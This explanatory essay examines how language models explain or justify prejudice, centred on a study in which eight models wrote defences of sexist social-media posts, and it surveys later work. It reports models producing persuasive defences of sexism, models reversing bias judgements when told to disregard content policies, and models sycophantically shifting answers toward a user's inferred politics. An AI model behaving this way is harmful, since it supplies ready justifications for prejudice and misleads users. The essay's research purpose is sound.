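# Language model explanations of prejudice: research tool and source of justifications

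## Explanation, excuse and justification

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state the reasons people give for sexist, racist or antisemitic views. Someone can ask a model why anyone would believe that a woman's highest duty is to be a homemaker and mother, and get a fluent answer in seconds. Researchers who study prejudice, a negative or demeaning attitude to people because of the group they belong to, could use such answers to map the arguments behind it and plan replies. A person who already holds the view could use the same answers to defend it. Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* that the arguments models give about sexism are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

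Much depends on what kind of answer the model gives. Take a man who believes the claim about homemakers, and suppose that an acquaintance wants to explain his belief:

> He grew up in a town where nearly every mother stayed at home and nearly every father earned the wages. His church taught that God wanted families to live this way, and the women he most admired did.

To excuse him, the acquaintance might say:

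> He is wrong about women, but he deserves some leniency. Nobody he trusted ever told him otherwise, and he would have lost his family if he had broken with the church.

And to justify the claim itself:

> He is right. Children do best with their mother at home, and no career matters as much as raising them.

An explanation is an account of what causes someone to hold a view or act on it. A feminist and a traditionalist could both accept all of the explanation above. An excuse is a reason to blame someone less for something wrong, so a speaker who offers one has to concede that the man is mistaken. A justification is a reason to think that a view or act is not wrong, so anyone who accepts it has nothing to excuse. A justification can still be a bad reason. Even if children did do better with a parent at home, which is an empirical question, it would not follow that the parent must be the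 mother, or that a woman without children has failed in a duty.

Testini (2024), in *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?*, takes from legal theory the idea that justifications extend to third parties but excuses do not. If Anna shoots a man in self-defence, a bystander may help her, or at least should not get in her way. If she shoots him while temporarily insane, she has an excuse, but the bystander has no right to help. By the same logic, an employer who accepts only the excuse for the man above has no reason to pass over mothers for promotion, while one who accepts the justification may think he does.

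A rationalisation is a justification that someone adopts to make an attitude they already hold look acceptable. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give the example of Dana, who gets a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, so she decides that the newspaper seller is a fool, that his papers were wet last week anyway, and that everybody keeps wrong change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether she would have kept her conclusion and looked for other reasons if these had not been available, and whether the same reasons would have failed to convince her if she had not wanted the money. Answering yes to both questions points to rationalisation but does not prove it.

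Racial prejudice seems to work similarly. In an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), which Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss, people assessed college applicants who had either strong test scores and mediocre school results or the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of racism tended to rank school results as more important when the Black applicant had the better test scores, and test scores as more important when the Black applicant had the better school results. Either ranking is a respectable opinion about admissions, and only the switch between them reveals the prejudice. So nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a text is a rationalisation. A husband who wants his dinner cooked and a theologian who has thought about the family for years may use the same sentences about motherhood. Text from a language model becomes a rationalisation when a reader adopts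 it as one, and a program that supplies another argument whenever one fails would make a rationalisation much quicker to find.

### Does explaining excuse?

People worried that explaining wrongdoing might excuse it long before language models existed. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants (2021), in *Excuse and justification*, starts from the French proverb that to understand all is to forgive all, and asks whether social science has this effect. He discusses atrocities, chiefly the Holocaust, and the writers he surveys disagree sharply. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, held that one must not understand what happened there, because understanding comes close to justifying. Bruno Bettelheim, a psychologist who had been a concentration camp prisoner himself, studied the minds of the prisoners but avoided studying those of the SS for much the same reason. The historian Christopher Browning and the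 psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Susan Fiske deny that their explanations excuse anyone. The social psychologist Arthur Miller, however, thinks that if social situations explain much of what perpetrators do, the perpetrators are partly exonerated.

Pleasants finds all of these positions too blunt. He also thinks that the writers who speak of justifying or forgiving have picked the wrong word. They are worried about excusing genocide. None of them supposes that it might turn out to be permissible, so justification is not in question, and only the victims can forgive. Setting justification aside makes sense for mass murder, but not for much everyday prejudice. Plenty of people think the claim about homemakers is true, and a reader inclined to agree with them could come to see the prejudice as justified.

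Explaining an act does not, by definition, excuse it. If it did, nobody could coherently accept an explanation of a crime and still blame the criminal, as Browning does. Pleasants suspects that the idea that explaining is excusing draws on a belief that social science can show that perpetrators could not have acted otherwise. Research can show that social pressure made it hard for people to refuse, but only a metaphysical argument about free will could try to show that they had no alternative, and that argument would apply to everyone who has ever acted, not just one group of killers.

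That weaker finding still matters to blame, so Pleasants thinks Browning's denial settles less than it seems to. An explanation may supply reasons to excuse someone, a link that Pleasants calls normative. The reasons concern either how hard it was to act differently or whether the person could have known that the act was wrong. His example is the German Order Police, who massacred Jewish civilians in Poland in 1942 and 1943. In Browning's account, most of the men knew that the killing was wrong and could have refused without official punishment, but gave in to pressure from the situation and the people around them. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same men, argued that they killed willingly because they believed it was right. Browning's explanation raises the question of how hard it was for the men to refuse, while Goldhagen's raises the question of whether they could have known that the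 killing was wrong. A reader can accept either explanation without excusing the men.

Testini objects that Pleasants overlooks how the source of ignorance affects blame. If the policemen failed to see that murder was wrong because they already despised Jews, their ignorance expresses the attitude people blame them for and hardly excuses them. If difficult external circumstances produced the false belief, there is less evidence of ill will. In an example Testini borrows, a person who grew up with homophobia in nineteenth-century England, where the law enshrined it and decent people shared it, is less to blame than someone who grew up with it in contemporary America. This seems right, and it means the excuse for the man in the small town depends on details that a short explanation may leave out, such as whether he ever met a woman who disagreed and how he responded to her.

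Reading or writing an explanation might also cause people to judge more leniently, whether or not they should, and psychologists have tested this in experiments. Pleasants points out that people cannot be aware of this influence while it is affecting them. Once they notice it, they have to ask whether the leniency is warranted, which returns them to the normative question. The setting probably matters too. Bacevic (2021) argues in *No such thing as sociological excuses?* that seeing whether a sociological explanation acts as an excuse requires looking at the social and political conditions around it. The same paragraph about the roots of sexism may have a different effect in a criminology seminar than in a chat window, where the reader has no teacher or classmates to argue with.

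Pleasants deliberately reaches no general verdict. An explanation informs the judgement of blame but never determines it. Even a man who kills to save his own life is not automatically excused, since a relative of the victims could reasonably call him a coward. Pleasants recommends an attitude he calls *Verstehen*, a sustained effort to imagine oneself in the other person's circumstances. Browning made that effort and admitted that in the policemen's place he could have been "either a killer or an evader". Such an admission may lead one to judge the perpetrators less harshly or oneself more harshly. Pleasants thinks that Browning, who excuses nobody, is committed to judging himself more harshly. The aim is to judge other people by the standard one would want them to apply in return.

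### When an explanation does justify

Pleasants allows one exception, for institutions and practices. An explanation that shows an institution is necessary for a tolerably decent way of life also shows that it is justified. Marxist historians argued that slavery in ancient Athens and Rome was intrinsic to the economies that kept those societies going, and so could not have been unjust. In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued similarly that every developed society has economic inequality because none could function without the incentives it provides. When a critic accused them of justifying inequality, Davis answered that they had only explained why it exists everywhere. Pleasants calls this answer naive or disingenuous, because to claim that an institution is necessary is to claim that it is justified. Such a claim may be false. For example, many people defend eating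 meat as necessary for health, but Pleasants thinks they have the science wrong.

The homemaker claim can take this form directly if someone says that societies assign the home to women because no society could raise its children otherwise. A stereotype is a belief rather than an institution, so the exception needs adapting, with reliability taking the place of necessity. Testini sets out the usual argument: a belief came from a reliable process, so it is to that extent justified. "The stereotype persists because it is accurate" makes this argument in one sentence. It has the form of a causal explanation, but anyone who asserts it also asserts that the stereotype is true. By contrast, a listener can accept that "the stereotype persists because people mostly see women in caring roles" and still think that the stereotype is false, unfair, or both.

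Judges have taken the step from accuracy to justification. The philosopher Erin Beeghly discusses *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), in which the US Supreme Court considered an immigration law that placed a heavier burden of proof on fathers than on mothers. The lawyer challenging the law argued that it was discriminatory because it rested on gender stereotypes. A majority of the justices disagreed. Justice Kennedy reasoned that a stereotype had to come from irrational or uncritical thinking, so a true and well-founded generalisation about mothers and fathers could not be one.

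Some evidence supports the claim that stereotypes about women and men are accurate. In *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, Koenig and Eagly (2014) asked Americans which jobs various social groups hold in disproportionate numbers, and the answers generally matched government data. The stereotypes of each group closely followed the traits that people associate with those jobs. PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* reports a study by Eagly and Judith Hall in which people were better at knowing which sex scores higher on a trait than at estimating by how much. Bian and Cimpian doubt that accuracy is the right measure. They argue that most stereotypes are generic beliefs, like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept with little regard to percentages. Lee Jussim replied in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*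 that the two had ignored the data.

Even if Jussim is right about the data, they do not justify the homemaker claim. Koenig and Eagly note that an accurate stereotype cannot show whether nature or upbringing causes a difference between groups, and that it biases judgements of people who do not fit it. Their explanation of why stereotypes are accurate also counts against the idea that the roles must stay as they are. When they described groups as moving into different jobs in the future, participants predicted stereotypes that followed the future jobs more than the present stereotype. A study of opinion polls across nations, described in the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, likewise found that gender stereotypes are broadly similar everywhere but respond to the position women and men hold in each country. Even if nine in ten full-time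 carers were mothers, that would not establish who ought to do the caring.

### Where a language model gets its arguments

A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. That writing includes feminist essays on housework, sermons on motherhood and forum posts by men who resent working women. A model that predicts all of these well can also continue all of them, and the user's request largely determines which kind of text it produces. It can therefore produce opposing arguments without holding either view.

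After this first stage, developers train the model further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its answers. Safety training is the part that aims to make harmful output less likely. One result is refusal, in which the model declines a request. Safety training changes how likely an answer is but does not necessarily remove the model's ability to give it. Guo and colleagues, who had eight models argue both sides of sexist social media posts, expected safety training to leave gaps.

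They looked for those gaps in implicit sexism, which people express through stereotypes, sarcasm or condescension rather than open hostility. Both readers and models find it harder to recognise than open abuse. The homemaker claim is a good example. It contains no insult and even flatters women, but it assigns them a place in life because of their sex.

Guo and colleagues sort the arguments on each side using Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong through distinct kinds of moral concern, called foundations. The version used in the study has six: care (concern about suffering and harm), equality (equal treatment), proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty (to family or group), authority (respect for leaders and traditions) and purity (a sense that some things are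 sacred and others degrading). A critic of the homemaker claim can say that it violates care and equality by narrowing women's choices. A defender may see purity in the idea of a sacred duty, and loyalty in the traditional family. Some critics of the theory doubt that the foundations apply across cultures, while others suspect that a single sense of harm underlies most moral judgement.

This account explains why the claim feels right to those who hold it, and it commits nobody to the claim. But it describes the view from the inside, in terms of what philosophers call motivating reasons, the considerations that favour an act or attitude in the person's own eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing and her supposed infidelity is his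 motivating reason, but nothing justifies what he does. An explanation of this kind must keep attributing the reasons to the person who holds them, with words such as "he believes that". "Many believers hold that motherhood is a woman's sacred duty" is part of an explanation, but without its first four words it becomes a justification.

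## How language models produce defences of sexist statements

Guo and colleagues asked language models to state arguments directly, without attributing them to someone with a phrase like "he believes that". They took social media posts from a dataset of sexist comments and told each model in one prompt to argue that a post was sexist and in another to argue that it was not. Eight models did both, usually in clear and relevant prose. The warning about dual use is based on that result and on ratings of how much the arguments helped people understand each side.

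### The posts

The posts come from Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), a set of 20,000 English-language comments. Its creators sorted the sexist ones into threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion. Guo and colleagues kept only the last two categories, which they treat as implicit sexism. They reasoned that almost everyone recognises explicit sexism as wrong, so any defence of it would be plainly malicious.

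This left 2,140 posts. Three annotators had labelled each one, and they often disagreed about whether it was sexist:

| Kind of post | Posts | Share on which annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Casual gendered slurs, profanities and insults | 910 | 30.5% |
| Gender stereotypes and supposedly fixed differences | 596 | 61.7% |
| Backhanded compliments | 91 | 72.5% |
| Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 68 | 55.9% |
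| Support for mistreating individual women | 107 | 56.1% |
| Support for systemic discrimination against women | 368 | 49.7% |

The homemaker claim would belong with the stereotypes, where the annotators disagreed on about six posts in ten. When a model produces an argument that such a post is not sexist, the conclusion therefore often matches one annotator's label. The set is also less implicit than its name suggests, because more than two-fifths of the posts are in the group for casual slurs and insults, which annotators disagreed about least.

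Guo and colleagues acknowledge that EDOS contains some wrong labels. They think this does little harm to their study because they did not train a model on the labels. Still, the model may have defended some posts that are not sexist, and in those cases it was right.

### The models and their instructions

The researchers began with 14 models and tried prompts on 50 of the posts. They kept the eight models that gave relevant and fluent answers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA-2, and Mistral, Vicuna, WizardLM, Zephyr, Falcon and GPT4ALL-j. Most were small even for the time.

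Claude 2 was not among the eight models because it declined to defend sexist posts. Guo and colleagues credit this to Anthropic's efforts to train it away from sexist, racist and toxic output. They mention the refusal only briefly and give no count, so it is hard to know how firm it was or whether another wording would have got round it. According to an appendix, some of the other models were also reluctant to write anything about certain posts. For those models, the researchers added a little randomness to the choice of words instead of always taking the most likely next word.

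Each prompt named the six moral foundations and included the post. The GPT-3.5 prompt then called for a one-sentence persuasive argument with a set opening. Defences had to begin "This sentence is not sexist because it aligns with moral values of". Criticisms had to begin by stating that the sentence was sexist because it violated certain moral foundations. The prompts for the other models were similar, though some had a looser length limit.

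The dictated opening probably influenced the replies. After declaring that the post is not sexist, a reply almost has to give a reason, and a refusal would have to break the format. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models could produce defences, but weaker evidence of how they would have responded to someone who simply entered a sexist post and asked for an opinion.

Models defended even posts that they had classified as sexist, so a failure to recognise sexism does not explain these defences. The classifications came from a separate test, in which the researchers mixed the 2,140 posts with 1,000 non-sexist comments and asked each model which were sexist. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed sexism and false alarms. Mistral scored 0.88 and Zephyr 0.86, while Falcon (0.59) and WizardLM (0.53) did little better than guessing.

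### How helpful the arguments were

To judge the quality of the arguments, Guo and colleagues drew 3.5% of the posts at random and collected what all eight models had written about them, a total of 600 pairs of a criticism and a defence. Six people, five women and one man, rated the texts, with two people rating each pair. All six were co-authors or closely connected with the project.

The raters found nearly all the texts comprehensible. Even GPT4ALL-j, which did worst, got the top mark for comprehensibility on 89% of its defences. Between 71% and 94% of the defences, depending on the model, got the top mark for relevance to the post.

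The raters also judged whether each text helped them understand the people who take that side, the most important rating for anyone hoping to learn about prejudice. Guo and colleagues report that defences scored higher than criticisms on this rating. They explain that the raters had found it hard to think of a defence themselves, so reading one helped them more. The figures only partly support this. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for arguments that a post is sexist and the second is for arguments that it is not. The last two columns give scores out of 100 from an automatic test.

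| Model | Very helpful | At least somewhat helpful | Relevance, sexist posts | Relevance, non-sexist posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% / 65% | 87% / 88% | 88.9 / 74.3 | 84.7 / 87.5 |
| Mistral | 58% / 56% | 88% / 90% | 94.8 / 79.8 | 97.2 / 80.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 63% / 54% | 92% / 89% | 96.1 / 81.7 | 92.0 / 76.3 |
| Vicuna | 63% / 56% | 85% / 87% | 96.0 / 81.0 | 95.0 / 74.4 |
| Falcon | 53% / 47% | 82% / 85% | 83.3 / 73.1 | 93.3 / 90.3 |
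| WizardLM | 63% / 52% | 90% / 94% | 95.9 / 81.8 | 90.6 / 81.4 |
| Zephyr | 58% / 60% | 83% / 85% | 95.0 / 79.2 | 97.4 / 87.9 |
| GPT4ALL-j | 43% / 47% | 71% / 78% | 85.6 / 71.9 | 92.3 / 77.2 |

Overall, the defences and criticisms look about equally helpful. Raters found defences "at least somewhat helpful" more often than criticisms for seven of the eight models, but "very helpful" more often for only three. Averaged over the models, defences were about two percentage points ahead on the first measure and about two behind on the second. With roughly 75 pairs per model and two raters per pair, one percentage point amounts to one or two ratings. On the "very helpful" measure, only GPT-3.5's defences did clearly better than its criticisms, while WizardLM's did clearly worse.

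If, as the researchers suggest, a defence is helpful because the reader could not have thought of it, then a high rating partly reflects how unfamiliar the argument was to six people working on a study of sexism. They might have rated an argument highly even if no sexist person had ever made it. The ratings therefore cannot show whether people who hold these views would recognise the reasons as their own.

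### Whether safety training weakened the defences

For the automatic test, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, score every argument in the collection for comprehensibility and relevance. The defences scored lower than the criticisms on relevance for all eight models, and on comprehensibility for all but GPT4ALL-j. This could be a sign that safety training worked.

The researchers checked this by running both prompts on 100 EDOS comments that annotators had labelled as not sexist. The denial was now the correct answer, so a model that had only learned to resist defending sexism should have had no trouble arguing for it. Yet the accusations still scored as more relevant for seven of the eight models. Only GPT-3.5 did better with the denials. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is easier to explain why a comment is sexist than why it is not, whether or not it is sexist, and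 that safety training does not fully explain the weaker defences.

The size of the gap supports them. On average, accusations scored about 14 points higher than denials on the sexist posts and about 11 points higher on the non-sexist ones. Safety training and any other differences between the two sets of comments are left to explain the remaining three points or so. GPT-3.5 may be an exception. Its accusations scored nearly 15 points higher than its denials on sexist posts but about three points lower on non-sexist ones, as one would expect if training had made a real difference to that model.

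One likely reason criticisms are easier to produce than defences is that a criticism has to find only one thing wrong with a post, whereas a defence has to answer everything a critic might object to. Another is that criticisms can be vague. To check that GPT-4's scores depended on the posts, the researchers also had it score arguments against other posts picked at random. Scores fell, as they should have, but criticisms paired with the wrong post still averaged 56 out of 100, compared with 46 for defences. A complaint about harmful stereotypes fits almost any sexist comment, and GPT-4 seems to have scored such complaints as relevant.

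The defences may not have been weaker. For four of the eight models, the human raters gave the top mark for relevance to defences more often than to criticisms, so they saw no consistent difference. GPT-4 may have marked down arguments in favour of sexist posts because of its own safety training.

### Which moral values the models cited

Guo and colleagues counted how often each model named each of the six foundations in its arguments. GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr mostly used care and equality to criticise posts, and made more use of proportionality, loyalty and authority to defend them. This resembles the divide researchers have reported between progressive and traditional views of women's place in society. One GPT-3.5 criticism was that a post spread harmful stereotypes and demeaned women, violating care and equality. One of its defences cited loyalty and authority, on the grounds that the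 writer wanted to protect and dominate a partner within a consensual relationship.

The models that were better at recognising sexism used different arguments for different kinds of post. When GPT-3.5 defended the mistreatment of women, it often cited proportionality, presenting the treatment as a fair result of what the women had done or who they were. Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Zephyr sometimes cited equality instead. When one post complained that women are free to hate men, LLaMA-2 defended it by citing the equal right of both sexes to express their opinions. Falcon, WizardLM and GPT4ALL-j tended to repeat the same arguments whatever the post.

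Mistral cited authority both to criticise and to defend posts. It criticised one post because the writer claimed the authority to make decisions about a woman's life. It defended another because the writer was exercising a right to decide about his own money, and held that having a child was the woman's decision and so her responsibility. Both arguments are familiar from debates about pregnancy and who should pay for its consequences. A keyword count records both as authority, but Mistral's arguments are about individuals running their own lives, whereas Moral Foundations Theory uses the word for respect towards leaders and traditions.

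Some defences failed more badly. One post advised a man that women are accessories and not worth getting too invested in. LLaMA-2 generated a defence that cited care and equality and described the post as recognising women's value as human beings, which is plainly false. In another case, GPT-3.5 cited authority and loyalty to defend a claim that feminists exploit women's fears, without explaining how either was relevant. Falcon repeatedly cited care in both criticisms and defences. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because the word was common in Falcon's training data, but the data they checked had been used to train Zephyr, so this remains a guess.

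These counts show less about the models' values than they seem to, because the prompt listed the six foundations and the model had to pick from them. Frequent mention of loyalty shows only that loyalty was a convenient word for arguing the assigned side. A questionnaire about the models' values would not necessarily have been better. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' scores on a moral foundations test with their behaviour and finds correlations that are negative or weakly positive. Guo and colleagues had wondered whether models would stick to values learned from human feedback or adjust their reasoning to the side they had to argue, and found that most adjusted.

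### A request for justification

The defences were responses to a prompt for a persuasive argument that a post is not sexist, which is a request for justification. Raters then assessed them as explanations, by judging whether the text helped them understand the moral values of people who believe the post is not sexist.

A moderator can put "some people think that" in front of a defence and treat it as a guess about motives, but a person who wants to defend the post can copy it unchanged. The guess may also be wrong. The man from the small town might agree that his view respects the family, although he holds it mainly because he grew up with it.

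Guo and colleagues could have asked the models why some people do not find a post sexist. The answers might have helped the raters just as much and been less useful to someone looking for a justification. Claude 2, which refused to defend the posts, might also have answered this milder request. The experiment does not show whether either is true.

The study also does not show whether the arguments persuade anyone. The prompt asked for persuasive arguments, but the raters did not judge how persuasive they were. Guo and colleagues say convincingness should be measured once there is a specific task, such as writing an empathetic reply to someone who holds sexist views.

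### The two conclusions

Guo and colleagues conclude that unguarded models threaten society because people can use them to defend hateful language on moral grounds. They also conclude that well-meaning people can use the models' ability to produce such defences to learn where sexist views come from. These people include educators and moderators planning interventions, and writers of counterspeech, which is a reply meant to weaken the effect of prejudiced speech. Guo and colleagues call for monitoring of language models and for safety mechanisms wherever people apply them to sensitive topics such as sexism.

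The evidence for the threat is mainly that defences were easy to get. Apart from Claude 2, the models supplied them for thousands of posts at very little cost. The researchers also argue that the defences match existing sexist beliefs and could strengthen them, especially if people used them on a large scale. That is plausible, but it comes from their own reading of the texts, and they did not measure whether reading a defence changed anyone's beliefs. The evidence for the benefit is the helpfulness ratings, which are limited because they came from only six raters, all of whom already knew the project.

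The comparison between models suggests that the two uses are hard to separate. Falcon's repetitive appeals to care would not convince many people that a post is harmless, and for the same reason researchers can learn very little about sexism from them, as Guo and colleagues point out. A model that wrote subtler defences would be more useful both for studying sexism and for justifying it. Guo and colleagues expect that better prompts alone would produce more persuasive defences. They also published the whole collection online, including the defences.

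### What newer models do

Newer models replaced all eight long ago, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. Later studies have had newer models judge whether something is biased, explain a bias the researchers had already pointed out, or argue for a prejudiced view in a different format.

Newer models seldom defend subtle sexism when they are free to choose a side. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025) collected 101 scenarios from internet forums and social media, and asked both people and models whether each was sexist and why. People answered "not sexist" 38% of the time and GPT-3, an early model, did so 49% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 gave that answer between 9% and 12% of the time. These three often answered that it depended, usually on the context or the speaker's intention. They also mentioned the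 effect on the person targeted in more than 80% of their answers, compared with 15% of people's answers.

Researchers studying why people dismiss subtle sexism will not learn much from a newer model's unprompted opinion, and have to request arguments that a statement is not sexist. Both people and GPT-3 often gave the argument that a statement could not be sexist because it was true, which is close to Justice Kennedy's reasoning about stereotypes. Other people called the behaviour rude but not sexist, which denies the charge without approving of the behaviour. One answer from Llama 3.1 came closer to excusing the act, describing it as something that could be seen as sexist but probably came from chivalry and was not meant to harm.

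Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, tested 12 models on scenarios that four existing datasets label as biased, involving race, religion, gender and other characteristics. DeepSeek-R1 called the scenarios unbiased 3% of the time, GPT-4o 12%, GPT-3.5 23% and the smallest version of Llama 3.1 33%. Larger models were not reliably better. The version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters missed 11% of the biases, while the version with 1.5 billion missed only 4%. Because the datasets label every scenario as biased, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "biased", so a low error rate does not prove good judgement.

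Liu and Chu also tried to change the models' verdicts by instructing them to disregard content policies and show bias against particular groups. The larger Llama 3.1 model then reversed 22% of its correct verdicts, while DeepSeek-V3 reversed about 1%.

Six of the models also explained why a scenario is biased, so their explanations correspond to the criticisms in the earlier study. The prompt in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) stated that the scenario showed stereotypical bias and requested a very short explanation. It did not request a defence of the biased view or an account of why anyone would hold it. Liu and Chu then recorded whether other models agreed with each explanation, and found no significant difference between the six. Three graduate students who checked 100 of the explanations agreed almost completely that the quality was high. Models tended to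 prefer their own explanations, which is a reason for caution whenever one model grades another.

Two other papers look for bias in the models' own verdicts. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rarely agreed with sexist statements in German. They agreed most with statements that endorse inequality, and the models that agreed most included "uncensored" ones, which probably lack safety training. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports that eight of ten models treated the sexes differently in at least one of two studies. It links part of this to a tendency, known from other research, for models to be more protective of women than of men in moral dilemmas. This protectiveness can itself be a form of sexism, and one questionnaire used to measure sexism includes the statement that men should cherish and protect women. A model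 could therefore condemn nearly every EDOS post and still favour a gentler version of the homemaker claim.

The closest thing to a replication for defences specifically is a set of staged debates. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 write more than 100,000 debates in seven languages, about a quarter of them on women's rights. One prompt had the models write both sides of a debate between an expert from a "modern region", who argues for women's freedom of dress, and an expert from a "stereotyped region", who defends restrictions on women's dress and movement as necessary for morality and family honour. In one GPT-4o debate, the conservative expert argues that women who give up modesty dishonour their families and corrupt society.

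Saeed and colleagues examined which of five groups the model would choose for each role, not how good the defences were. In the English debates on women's rights, the models chose an Arab as the conservative between 86% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, and never chose a Westerner. Choosing at random would have given each group about 20%. In Hindi, Llama 3 chose an Indian as the conservative in 71% of debates. The researchers acknowledge that the word "stereotyped" in the prompt may have encouraged these choices. A debate has the advantage that a character voices the defence and an opponent answers it. Here, though, the models attributed the sexist view to an ethnic group, which is also a form of prejudice.

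*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with requests more like those of an ordinary user. Each prompt stated an opinion and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence either for or against the opinion. The ten topics included whether LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life, but not sexism, so the results apply to sexism only by analogy.

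A model that ignored the instructions and always gave its own view would comply half the time by accident. Across all topics, Gemini 3 Pro complied 84% of the time, GPT-5 Nano 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. On LGBT rights, the six models averaged 63%. Half of the instructions on that topic called for an answer against equal rights, so even if the models followed every instruction to argue in favour, they must also have followed about a quarter of the instructions to argue against. Adas and colleagues add that on matters of opinion the models tended to select arguments for the side they had taken and leave out the rest. Letting the models reason for longer made no real difference. Stating the opinion without instructing the model to support it had a much weaker effect.

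Newer models refuse many harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied with 21% of them, ranging from 8% for the most cautious model to 38% for the least cautious. But these requests covered harm in general, including violent and sex-related crimes, and a polite request to defend a remark about motherhood may not look harmful. It is unknown whether a current Claude model would decline to defend the EDOS posts, as Claude 2 did.

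## Whether the generated arguments reflect what prejudiced people think

Suppose a researcher asks a model why people believe that a woman's highest duty is to be a homemaker and mother, and the model answers that children do better with their mother at home. The researcher might conclude that this argument circulates in society, that people who hold the belief would give it if asked, or that it causes them to hold the belief. Guo and colleagues hoped that generated defences could show where sexist views come from, which is a question about causes.

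Finding an argument in posts, sermons or speeches is enough to show that it circulates. Generated text is also some evidence of this, because a model trained on human writing tends to reproduce common arguments, though it can also combine familiar phrases into an argument that nobody makes. Researchers can find out whether believers would give the argument by asking them, preferably before showing them any list of reasons. It is harder to establish that the argument causes the belief, since the reason people give may be a rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's test for rationalisation is whether the person would keep the belief if this reason were not available. Applying it takes an experiment that weakens people's confidence in the reason and then measures the belief. Generated text can suggest which reasons to test, but it is not evidence about the result.

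Fidelity is how closely generated arguments match the ones that people who hold a view actually give and find persuasive. No published study seems to have measured it for defences of sexism. Researchers have compared models with people on survey answers, moral vocabulary and free-text opinions, and their results show several ways in which generated reasons can differ from people's real ones.

### What the question puts into the answer

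If a man's real reason for a prejudiced view is that his wife seemed happier after she left her job, that reason doesn't obviously fit any of the six moral foundations Guo and colleagues list.

Subtle differences in wording can change a model's answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious political topics. Some questions came in pairs that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in at most 0.9%. Building an assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public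 services, had a larger average effect than loaded terms did. A researcher who asks why people value "traditional families" may therefore get different reasons from one who asks why people want to "confine women to the home".

The answers also depend on who appears to be asking. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards the user's side. On a five-point scale, the answers given to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also reports a large shift when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican.

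Those experiments measured which side a model took, while *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) examined the moral reasons models gave. The prompts described a situation, stated whether it was moral or immoral, and included a liberal or conservative identity. Simmons then used three dictionaries to count moral words in the replies of four early models. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also draw heavily on loyalty, authority and purity. The models' replies differed in the predicted direction in 49 of 60 comparisons, and the 11 exceptions were all tiny.

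This is weak evidence that the generated arguments reflect what people think, because the models reproduced a difference that researchers have found in people. But a model that had learned only the stereotype of each side would probably reproduce it too. In a separate comparison, Simmons found that a GPT-3.5 model's moral vocabulary was generally further from the human consensus than individual people's was.

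### Softened answers

Safety training could remove the content that researchers of prejudice need. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for signs of this in simulated survey respondents. They gave three models 5,441 profiles that included race, age, gender, politics and church attendance, and had the models answer ten questions from a 2020 American election survey. For nine of the questions, they marked the most socially acceptable answer. They calculated a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when the simulated respondents lean further towards that answer than the real ones. The average score was 0.117 for the larger Llama 3.1 model, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.224 for the smaller Llama.

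One question close to the homemaker claim was whether it is better, worse or no different when the man has a paid job and the woman looks after the household. Most real respondents said it makes no difference. The smaller Llama leaned towards "worse", with a gap of 0.240, and the larger one only slightly. GPT-4.1-mini leaned away from "worse", although it favoured the acceptable answer on every other question, including those on racial diversity and refugees. Researchers therefore cannot simply assume that models understate sexism and adjust the results to compensate.

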